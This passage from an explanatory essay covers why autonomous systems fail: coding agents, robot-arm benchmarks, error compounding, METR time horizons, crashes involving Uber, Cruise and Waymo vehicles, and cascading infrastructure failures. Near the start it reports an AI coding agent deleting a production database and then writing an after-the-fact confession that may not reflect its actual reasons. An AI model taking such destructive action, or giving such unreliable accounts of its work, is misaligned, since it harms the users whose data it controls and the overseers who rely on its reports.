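Calculating an incident rate requires the number of jobs that agents finished safely, as well as a complete list of incidents. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. That may be true, but checking it would require counting the changes made with and without the tools, and the failures in each group. AISI published a total, but it covers models working with their filters off on a hard and sometimes faulty task.

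The agents' own explanations are weak evidence of their reasons. Cursor wrote its confession after the deletion, when Crane asked it to explain itself. A language model given the log of a failure can write a plausible account of what went wrong, whether or not that account describes what produced the command. Words such as "guessed" may appear only because apologies for such mistakes usually contain them. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises readers to treat the self-reported details skeptically.

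This matters because the two possible failures at PocketOS need different fixes. A language-model agent leaves no list of predicted states that an engineer could check for "production data deleted". What it wrote before acting is only a rough guide, since such agents often depart from their stated plans.

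## Why autonomous systems fail outside familiar conditions

If the agent at PocketOS mistook the live database for a test copy, its plan was reasonable but based on a false assumption. Autonomous systems often make this kind of mistake when their surroundings differ from what their designers expected or from their training data.

Computer scientists were already calling this brittleness in the 1980s. They were describing expert systems, which applied hundreds of hand-written rules to a narrow subject and failed in situations those rules didn't cover. John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics, would prescribe only two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before that, because MYCIN had no rules about how an illness develops over time. Many researchers later turned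 from writing rules to learning from examples, but learned systems still fail in situations their examples don't cover. In *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), a collection of workshop papers, Bobrow and colleagues still describe software as "notoriously brittle" in situations it wasn't designed or trained for.

### When the examples run out

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a learned system's training data and those it encounters in use. Training reduces the system's average error on the training examples, but a small error there is weak evidence of how the system will perform on cases unlike them. If every training picture comes from one camera mounted in one position, training does not penalize a rule that works only from that position.

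Such rules often rely on incidental cues, features that happened to go with the right answer in the examples. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop chores for a simulated robot arm. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, a model called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When they changed instructions to name a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original object.

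Several models coped well with extra clutter but badly when the target object was in a new position. They had apparently learned where the object usually was rather than how to recognize it. In familiar scenes, a model can infer the task from the arrangement of objects and score well without using the instruction. Anyone who saw only the standard score would reasonably think that the robot arm was following the instruction.

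### When the plan no longer fits

Conditions can also change after the planner has finished. If someone locks a door on the parcel robot's route, the robot will at least notice. A harder case is when the robot can still perform an action but the action no longer has its usual effect.

To study such failures, Bobrow and colleagues simulated a car that starts a turn on a patch of ice and slides off course. The ordinary agent turns the wheel further, because its model predicts that this will make the car turn more, and crashes into the building on the corner. A second version compares each change it predicted with the change it observes. When the two differ, it suspends its route, steers in the direction of the slide and brakes. It misses the turning, stops beyond the ice and plans a new route. It also adds ice to its list of hazards and drives round the next patch.

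The ordinary version constantly corrected its course, so replanning does not help if the planner keeps using the same wrong model. The other version did not need to know about ice in advance, but it needed a way to notice that its model did not match what was happening, and a safe action to take next. Its designers supplied both and tested them in one simple scenario. Even there, the agent has to decide whether the road is slippery or the brakes have failed, because each requires a different change to its model.

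### How small errors add up

A long task can fail even if each step is very reliable. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, this rises to about 90%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

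These figures hold only if one failed step ruins the task. If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Catching a mistake therefore helps as much as avoiding it, provided that the mistake can be undone, as when the robot drops a towel rather than a glass.

The arithmetic also assumes independence, meaning that a failure on one step doesn't change the odds of failure on the others. Real failures often cluster. Suppose a gripper jams on one day in a hundred and fails at everything that day. It succeeds at 99% of steps overall, but it also completes 99% of its 100-step jobs. Failures cluster in software agents too. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at a set of customer-service tasks. If the attempts were independent,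 it would succeed eight times out of eight on about 2% of tasks. The actual figure was 25%, presumably because some of the tasks were easy for it and others nearly impossible.

Dependence between errors is harmful when one mistake makes the next more likely. A robot arm that drifts slightly off course receives images unlike those in its training data, so it is more likely to err again and drift further.

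Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. (The action model in π0.7 learns in this way.) Suppose that the learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert gets into, that the task has T steps, and that a bad step costs at most 1. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε. After it, the learner may be lost for all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. Adding this up over T steps gives

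J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost. With ε = 0.001, the extra cost could reach 10 on a task of 100 steps and 40 on a task of 200. If mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, it would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the learner never recovers. In 2011, Ross and Bagnell published a remedy with Geoffrey Gordon. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and these corrections go into the training data. With this method, if recovering from a mistake adds at most u to the total penalty, the extra penalty grows roughly as uTε, in proportion to the length of the task.

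The form of a robot's movement commands may also matter. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) rotated the frame of reference in which a simulated arm carried out its commands, as happens when the calibration between camera and arm drifts. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs small movements relative to the arm's current position, fell from 96.6% to 67.3%. X-VLA, which outputs the position the arm should reach, fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%. The researchers hypothesize that a fixed target lets each command correct the previous command's error, while errors in relative movements can accumulate. However, the two models also differ in other ways.

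### What happens when someone moves the camera

Fei and colleagues changed seven things about the LIBERO tasks, one at a time, and left the chores the same. These are success rates in percent for four of the ten models they tested:

| Model | Standard | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
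| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

Combining two changes usually reduced performance more than their separate effects would predict. Models with an extra camera on the wrist lost less performance when the lighting changed, because the close-up view changes less.

The paper calls the changes modest, but some are substantial, moving the camera by as much as 75° around the scene or doubling its distance. A person would still manage the chore, but an engineer might well consider that a different installation. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, changed the tasks as well as the scene, and in some of its settings, models that normally scored over 90% fell to zero.

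*LIBERO-RIG* is more informative about small changes because it has five levels of severity. It varies only the robot's hardware and setup, such as the camera mount, the control rate and the wear on the gripper pads. Average success across eight models was 93.2% with nothing changed, and fell to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% as severity increased. At the lowest level, where the camera twists by 2° or commands come out 5% too strong or too weak, success barely falls. The average decline is gradual, but an average over many faults and models can hide sharp drops in particular combinations. Cosmos Policy, for instance, succeeded 97.3% of the time normally and 41.9% when its control loop ran at other rates.

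Adding noise to the arm position reported to the models left success at 93%, evidently because they locate the arm from camera images. But 2 cm of noise in the controller's own estimate of that position cut OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks from 96% to 47%.

Standard scores don't show how differently models respond to disturbances. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance. Two models that both scored exactly 95% on the undisturbed tasks scored 7.7 points apart on the disturbed ones. Two of the seven models almost never succeeded when given distracting instructions, while another's main weakness was motion blur.

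All of these tests took place in simulation, mostly with one type of arm. They can isolate a cause, which trials on physical robots rarely can, but the percentages don't measure how often a physical arm will fail in a real kitchen.

### Software agents on longer jobs

Khanal and colleagues measured how the reliability of software agents changes with the length of the job. They gave ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. The figures are percentages of runs that succeeded:

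| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 84.8 | 79.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 34.3 |
| Average of all ten | 76.3 | 59.8 | 50.5 | 52.1 |

GLM-4.5 Air was the best model on the shortest tasks but only fourth on the longest, so short tests are a poor way to choose an agent for long tasks. With credit for partly finished tasks, programming scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks, while document scores hardly changed. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a programming task of similar length. This fits the arithmetic above, in which errors build up with the number of steps rather than the time a task takes.

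The paper also claims that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Its own numbers don't support this very well. It treats a task of 30 to 120 minutes as about four times as long as a short one, so if errors were independent, each model's success rate would be its short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than that. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, most of the models did worse than predicted. I would not rely on either result, since the longer tasks also differ in difficulty.

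An agent can also make mistakes because it has too many options. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues had twelve models write complete plans using a given set of software tools. GPT-5 did best, with 74.5% of its plans correct. On a subset of these tasks, adding tools that looked relevant but weren't lowered GPT-5's score from 77.3% to 55.4%. When it chose one to three actions at a time and could see the results of earlier ones, the extra tools lowered its score by only 6.7 points. Another language model judged the responses, and none of the tested models is newer than 2025.

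The most widely quoted measure of how well models handle long tasks is METR's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That success rate is too low for most work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. If failures arrived at a constant rate, the chance of finishing a task of length t would be 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of h, and a 99% horizon about a seventieth.

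The real gap has been wider. METR's first figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in March 2025, were about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, they were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Tasks of the same length evidently vary a lot in how hard they are for a model, so it fails at even some short ones.

The 50% and 80% time horizons are both growing fast. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer term. AISI estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that pace, even with the elevenfold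 gap between Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons, models would be able to do a job four times out of five a little over a year after they could do it half the time. Reaching 99% would take longer, and that level of reliability matters more for a robot carrying medicines.

### Demonstrations and surprises

Control engineers had reasons to distrust good demonstrations long before these benchmarks. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, observe that modern simulation and prototyping make it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". The safety researcher David Woods later named this Doyle's catch. Alderson and Doyle argue that making a system work under ideal conditions usually takes a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it work despite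 worn parts, unusual surroundings and growth in scale. A robot that folds laundry perfectly on a stage may therefore still need most of its engineering work.

They also define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a given set of disturbances, so anyone who calls a robot robust has to say which property and which disturbances they mean. The calibration fault in *LIBERO-RIG* hardly affected X-VLA, but twisting the main camera on its mount cut the model's success rate to 32.9%. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 67.3% and 70.1% of the time under the same two faults, so which model is more robust depends on the fault.

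Alderson and Doyle also make the stronger claim that complex systems are "robust yet fragile". The mechanisms that protect a system against expected disturbances create new weaknesses, and automatic controls are the main source. Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two flight computers, one as a backup. On the first flight the main computer crashed, and the rocket switched to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The fault was in code left over from Ariane 4 that the rocket didn't need during this phase of the flight. A backup computer protects against broken hardware but not against an error in software that both computers run.

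Nobody can list every disturbance a system will face, so Woods asks how it responds to one that isn't on the list. He calls the ability to extend performance in that situation graceful extensibility, and treats it as the opposite of brittleness. In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, he describes a system as successful within limits that keep moving because the world changes and resources are finite. A system that can't extend its performance at those limits will collapse. Woods (2018) adds that a system must be able to recognise that a plan no longer fits, and to change it, before a surprise occurs. For a delivery robot, this could mean having some spare battery, a safe place to stop and a person with time to answer its call.

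The simulated car on ice had a little of this ability. Current agents have it unevenly. Sun and colleagues included unsolvable tasks that agents should decline. GPT-5 declined 80% of those with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 72% and 19%, respectively. Both models produced plans for the rest.

The theory of graceful extensibility is hard to test. Woods states it as ten "proto-theorems" and says they need empirical work. The theory is better at explaining a collapse afterwards than at predicting how much spare capacity a system needs.

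### What scale and varied training change

If brittleness were a fixed property of learned systems, more and better training would not help much. It does help. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, and its average under all seven kinds of change rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Every one of the seven improved, so this test shows no sign of a new weakness in exchange for the old ones. (It could only have found one among the changes that it tested.)

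Newer models score higher. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% on the same benchmark for ABot-M0, which had no training on the varied scenes, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, 2.1 points above the strongest competitor.

| Model | Reported | All changes | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | October 2025 | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT after varied training | October 2025 | 79.5% | 92.8% | 30.3% |
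| ABot-M0 | October 2026 | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| ΔWAM | October 2026 | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% |

These are the developers' own figures, but an improvement from about 70% to 88% in a year is hard to reconcile with the view that such models only memorise. The gains are uneven. Varied training fixed the camera problem but did little for changes in the arm's starting position, while ΔWAM shows the opposite pattern. The score of another 2026 design, described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, still fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

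*LIBERO-RIG* gives the clearest evidence that training on unusual images doesn't prepare a model for faults that leave the image unchanged. It compares the original OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained on the *LIBERO-Plus* changes. With the main camera twisted, the version with the added training succeeded 86.7% of the time, against 70.1% for the original. On calibration drift and the other faults outside the camera, their success rates were within 2 percentage points of each other.

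Broad pretraining might prepare robots for more unfamiliar conditions, because developers don't have to anticipate each one. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports good results under varied conditions after robot training on the standard scenes alone, and credits the large vision-language model it builds on. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* compares models and attributes their differences in robustness to how the vision-language model's output reaches the part that moves the arm, rather than to the vision-language model itself. If that is right, a larger vision-language model won't make a robot less brittle unless developers also change how its output reaches that part.

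## What driverless cars show about brittleness in use

The tests in the previous section took place in simulation, but driverless cars have met unfamiliar conditions on public streets. They are goal-directed robots, since someone gives the car a destination and the car chooses its own lanes, speeds and stops. Investigators have reconstructed some of the cars' failures to a fraction of a second.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise taxi dragged one along the road in 2023. Both cars represented their surroundings incorrectly. In 2025, a power cut set off a cascade of failures in which Waymo's taxis blocked streets.

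### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph, and she died. An operator was sitting behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The US government's transport accident investigators published the software's record in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its mind about what she was:

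| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it didn't treat crossing the road as a likely goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross mid-block, because its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators said they routinely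 met people doing so.

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Only braking beyond the limits Uber had set could have prevented the crash. Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in that situation, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The operator could take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her when it began. When the second ended, the software still couldn't prevent the crash within its limits, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and planned a gentle slowdown.

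This failure came mainly from a wrong domain model. If a cyclist really had been riding along the next lane, driving on at 44 mph would have hurt nobody. But an underspecified goal also contributed, because in the last 1.2 seconds the prediction was correct and the braking rule gave no weight to reducing the speed of impact.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked at once even if braking could only reduce the force of a crash. Uber also kept the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on. It had previously disabled this system, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, a car using the factory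 system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her path and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The taxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

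The car's software was designed to bring it to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. It stopped the car on the spot after a serious collision, but could first move it to the outermost lane after a milder one. An analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, traces the wrong choice to two errors (Cruise, 2024). Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as one with the side of the car. The map also mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software didn't identify the car as already being in the outermost one. If the software had got either fact right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

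Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The car eventually stopped because a wheel slipped against the woman's legs and the software misclassified the slip as a problem with the car. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

Accounts differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concludes that the taxi might still have hit her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, cites another part of the same analysis, according to which the taxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Few people could react that fast, but companies claim fast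 reactions as one of the advantages of driverless cars.

Nobody defends the car's second movement, when it pulled over after the impact. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The cause was again a wrong domain model, since pulling over could have been sensible if the car had only taken a light knock to the side. Koopman objects to the rule of pulling over itself, arguing that a car that may have hit a person shouldn't move until it is clear where that person is. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests the designers may have been responding to public criticism of stranded Cruise taxis that blocked traffic. If so, they gave too much weight to clearing the road.

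California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), a filing with the US road safety regulator. It then recalled 950 units of the software because the software might wrongly try to move a car to the roadside after a crash (NHTSA, 2023). Every driverless car needed a software update to fix this before returning to service.

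### Waymo in San Francisco, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. So many cars did this at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in streets that were already congested. Videos showed cars standing in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025).

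A backlog like this can grow fast. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes for an answer.

Some of the stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, points out that clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

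The cars were designed to handle dark signals, and asking for confirmation was a reasonable precaution for any one car. The harm came from the links between the power supply, the signals, the remote staff and the street. Waymo says the gridlock was caused mainly by the scale of the outage, which is plausible, but the company has an interest in saying so. Its account also omits the number of requests and the length of the delays.

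Waymo paused the service and had its cars park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began updating the whole fleet with information about regional outages, so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but if the cars send fewer requests for human review, some of their mistakes will go uncaught.

The Cruise car moved without waiting for help, and the Waymo cars waited too long for it. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote staff after any collision. Because collisions are rare, few cars would be waiting and blocking streets at any moment, whereas a power cut can cause thousands of requests for help in a day.

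### The record on average

Individual failures don't show how often driverless cars crash compared with human drivers. The best evidence on this concerns Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a third, based on insurance claims.

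| Miles without a human driver | What the researchers counted | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Claims for property damage | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Claims for bodily injury | 92% |

Kusano and colleagues later extended their comparison to 56.7 million miles and split it into eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injuries in single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly.

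These comparisons depend on finding human drivers in similar conditions. People don't report every minor crash, and they drive older cars on different roads. The 7.1-million-mile comparison corrected for under-reporting, vehicle type and road type, and the insurance study matched drivers by postal area. The insurance study also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. The reductions hardly changed, at 86% and 90%, so Waymo's newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Liability claims leave out some crashes, such as those in which nobody makes a claim.

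The evidence on deaths is much weaker. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that severe crashes are much rarer than minor ones, so it takes far more miles to compare their rates. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the right order of magnitude for the United States. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average two fatal crashes over that distance, with about a 14% chance of having none.

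Waymo's figures also don't show that other companies' cars are safe. In San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often. The data covered only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. The NTSB is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a student on foot, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened its own evaluation in January 2026.

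### Safer on average, but different

Driverless cars can lower the overall crash rate substantially while introducing new kinds of failure. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 70 of them because of drink, distraction or speeding. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet has five crashes in situations where people crash for those reasons, ten of other familiar kinds, and five that an attentive person would never have had. That is 80% fewer crashes in total, but a quarter of those that remain look absurd to a human driver.

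For someone choosing how to travel, the 80% matters more than how strange the remaining crashes are. Keeping such a fleet off the road because of five bizarre crashes would mean accepting 80 extra ones. But engineers should still prevent those five if they can. Koopman recounts that after the dragging, Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and citing the company's overall safety record. Even if that record had been excellent, every car with the same software could have made the same mistake in the same situation.

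### When every car has the same fault

Unlike a human driver's bad habit, which mostly stays with that driver, a fault in a fleet's software is in every car. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck each day. If the causes are independent, about one taxi gets stuck each day, and a recovery crew can deal with it. If the taxis share a cause, such as how they respond to traffic lights that have lost power, the streets may be clear for 999 days and have 1,000 stuck taxis on the next. The average is still one a day, but the city can't cope with 1,000 at once.

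The second case may barely show up in crash statistics, because a taxi that blocks a junction without hitting anything hasn't crashed, even if an ambulance has to go another way. The power cut could therefore leave Waymo's comparison with human drivers almost unchanged.

Shared software also has an advantage, because a company that finds a fault can correct it in every car, which no one could do for a city's human drivers. But the correction comes after the failure, and any mistake in it also reaches every car.

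### The handover problem

All three companies relied on people to help when the software couldn't handle a situation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often works poorly. Designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to a person, who therefore gets the hardest cases. Because the machine does the routine work, the person also gets little practice and loses skill. Between emergencies, the person only watches the machine, which people can't do well for long. A very reliable machine may therefore need a better-trained operator than an unreliable one does.

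The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failure to guard against operators' inattention as a contributing cause. It also cites research that found people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and its supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the camera inside the car. Uber later went back to two operators and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator in the driver's seat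 looks away for several seconds.

Koopman argues that Cruise took the safety drivers out of its cars too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. He is probably right about the dragging, because the impact would have got anyone's attention. He also thinks a safety driver might have slowed down before the first impact. That is less certain, because the driver would have had to be watching closely after what might have been hours of uneventful driving.

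Remote staff don't have to watch every car constantly, because the car calls them. But they join a scene they haven't been following, and Cruise's staff apparently saw the scene on slightly delayed video. Remote staff may also have had little practice with the worst cases. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, but those would have taught staff little about a day with thousands of dark signals. Companies could rehearse such days, and Koopman recommends regular crisis drills. But practice can't make up for too few staff to answer the calls, and a team large enough for a citywide power cut would have little to do on most days.

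## How a local error spreads through infrastructure

Waymo's taxis blocked streets in San Francisco because a power cut, dark traffic signals and a queue for remote staff compounded each other. Since the early 1980s, sociologists have studied why failures spread like this in some systems, and engineers have modelled how far they spread. This research began with nuclear plants and electricity grids, and several teams have recently looked for the same effects among AI agents that pass work to one another.

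### Normal accidents

In 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The sociologist Charles Perrow responded with a theory of such accidents. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, classifies technologies by two properties, which Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, defines roughly as follows:

- Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in sequences that are unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible.
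- Tight coupling means that there is no slack or buffer, so a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene.

A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in ways that operators don't understand in time. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. Other systems have only one of these properties, such as a dam, which is tightly coupled but whose parts interact in simple ways, or a university, which is complex but where a problem in one department can usually wait.

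He also doubts that more safeguards will prevent them. Every alarm, backup or automatic shutdown is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The delivery robots were also stranded by a safeguard, the rule that parked the lifts when a fire door stayed open. Loosening the coupling would help, but the slack it requires makes a system less efficient.

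Safeguards may still do more good than harm. A particular backup may prevent a hundred accidents for each one it causes, and Perrow's theory offers no way to calculate that ratio. The theory is also hard to refute, because "normal" implies no particular accident rate, so even 40 safe years at a plant are compatible with it.

In the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley set out to explain why some organisations run dangerous, tightly coupled technology with very few accidents. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, they studied air traffic control, US Navy aircraft carriers and the power grid of Pacific Gas and Electric. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found that authority on the carriers was much more flexible in daily work than the strict rank and rules they had expected. Even the lowest-ranking sailor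 on deck could stop flight operations on seeing a danger, and crews checked each other's work.

Perrow treats redundancy as a source of accidents, while the Berkeley group thinks it improves safety. They can both be right, because a backup pump adds interactions but a second person watching the pump may notice an interaction nobody planned. The Berkeley evidence is limited, though, because the researchers chose organisations with good records. Roberts also cautions, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, that the units they studied didn't necessarily represent the whole organisation.

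The carrier crew's methods also take time. If an automatic controller acts within milliseconds, people can prepare for a failure and clean up afterwards, but they can't improvise while it is happening.

### When a failed line shifts its load

Suppose three lines carry 180 megawatts (MW) to a city and share the load equally. Each line switches off if it has to carry more than its limit. If line A fails, the others take over its share:

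| Stage | Line A (limit 100 MW) | Line B (limit 85 MW) | Line C (limit 100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A fails | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| B overloads and switches off | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| C overloads and switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One failure has blacked out the city, although B and C worked as designed. If the city had been using 150 MW, B and C would have carried 75 MW each and stayed on. A 20% increase in demand therefore turns a single failure into a total blackout.

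In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, Motter and Lai model how one failure spreads through a large network. Because spare capacity costs money, they assume that each node can carry only a fixed multiple of its normal load. When a node fails, its traffic takes new routes and may overload other nodes, so disabling a single important node can bring down much of the network. Most nodes are less critical. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, a 2025 review, reports that removing one node at random is an inefficient way to break up a network, even when capacities are low.

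*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) found that, in simulations with 50% spare capacity on every link, overloads could occur far from the link that failed. A controller that monitors only its own neighbourhood could miss them.

### Counting failures instead of tracing them

A real power grid has too many possible sequences of overloads for engineers to list. In *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004) therefore ask how many further failures each failure causes on average.

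Suppose a disturbance causes θ failures on average, and each failure causes λ more. The next round then adds θλ failures, the one after that θλ², and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total is

E[M] = θ + θλ + θλ² + … = θ/(1 − λ),

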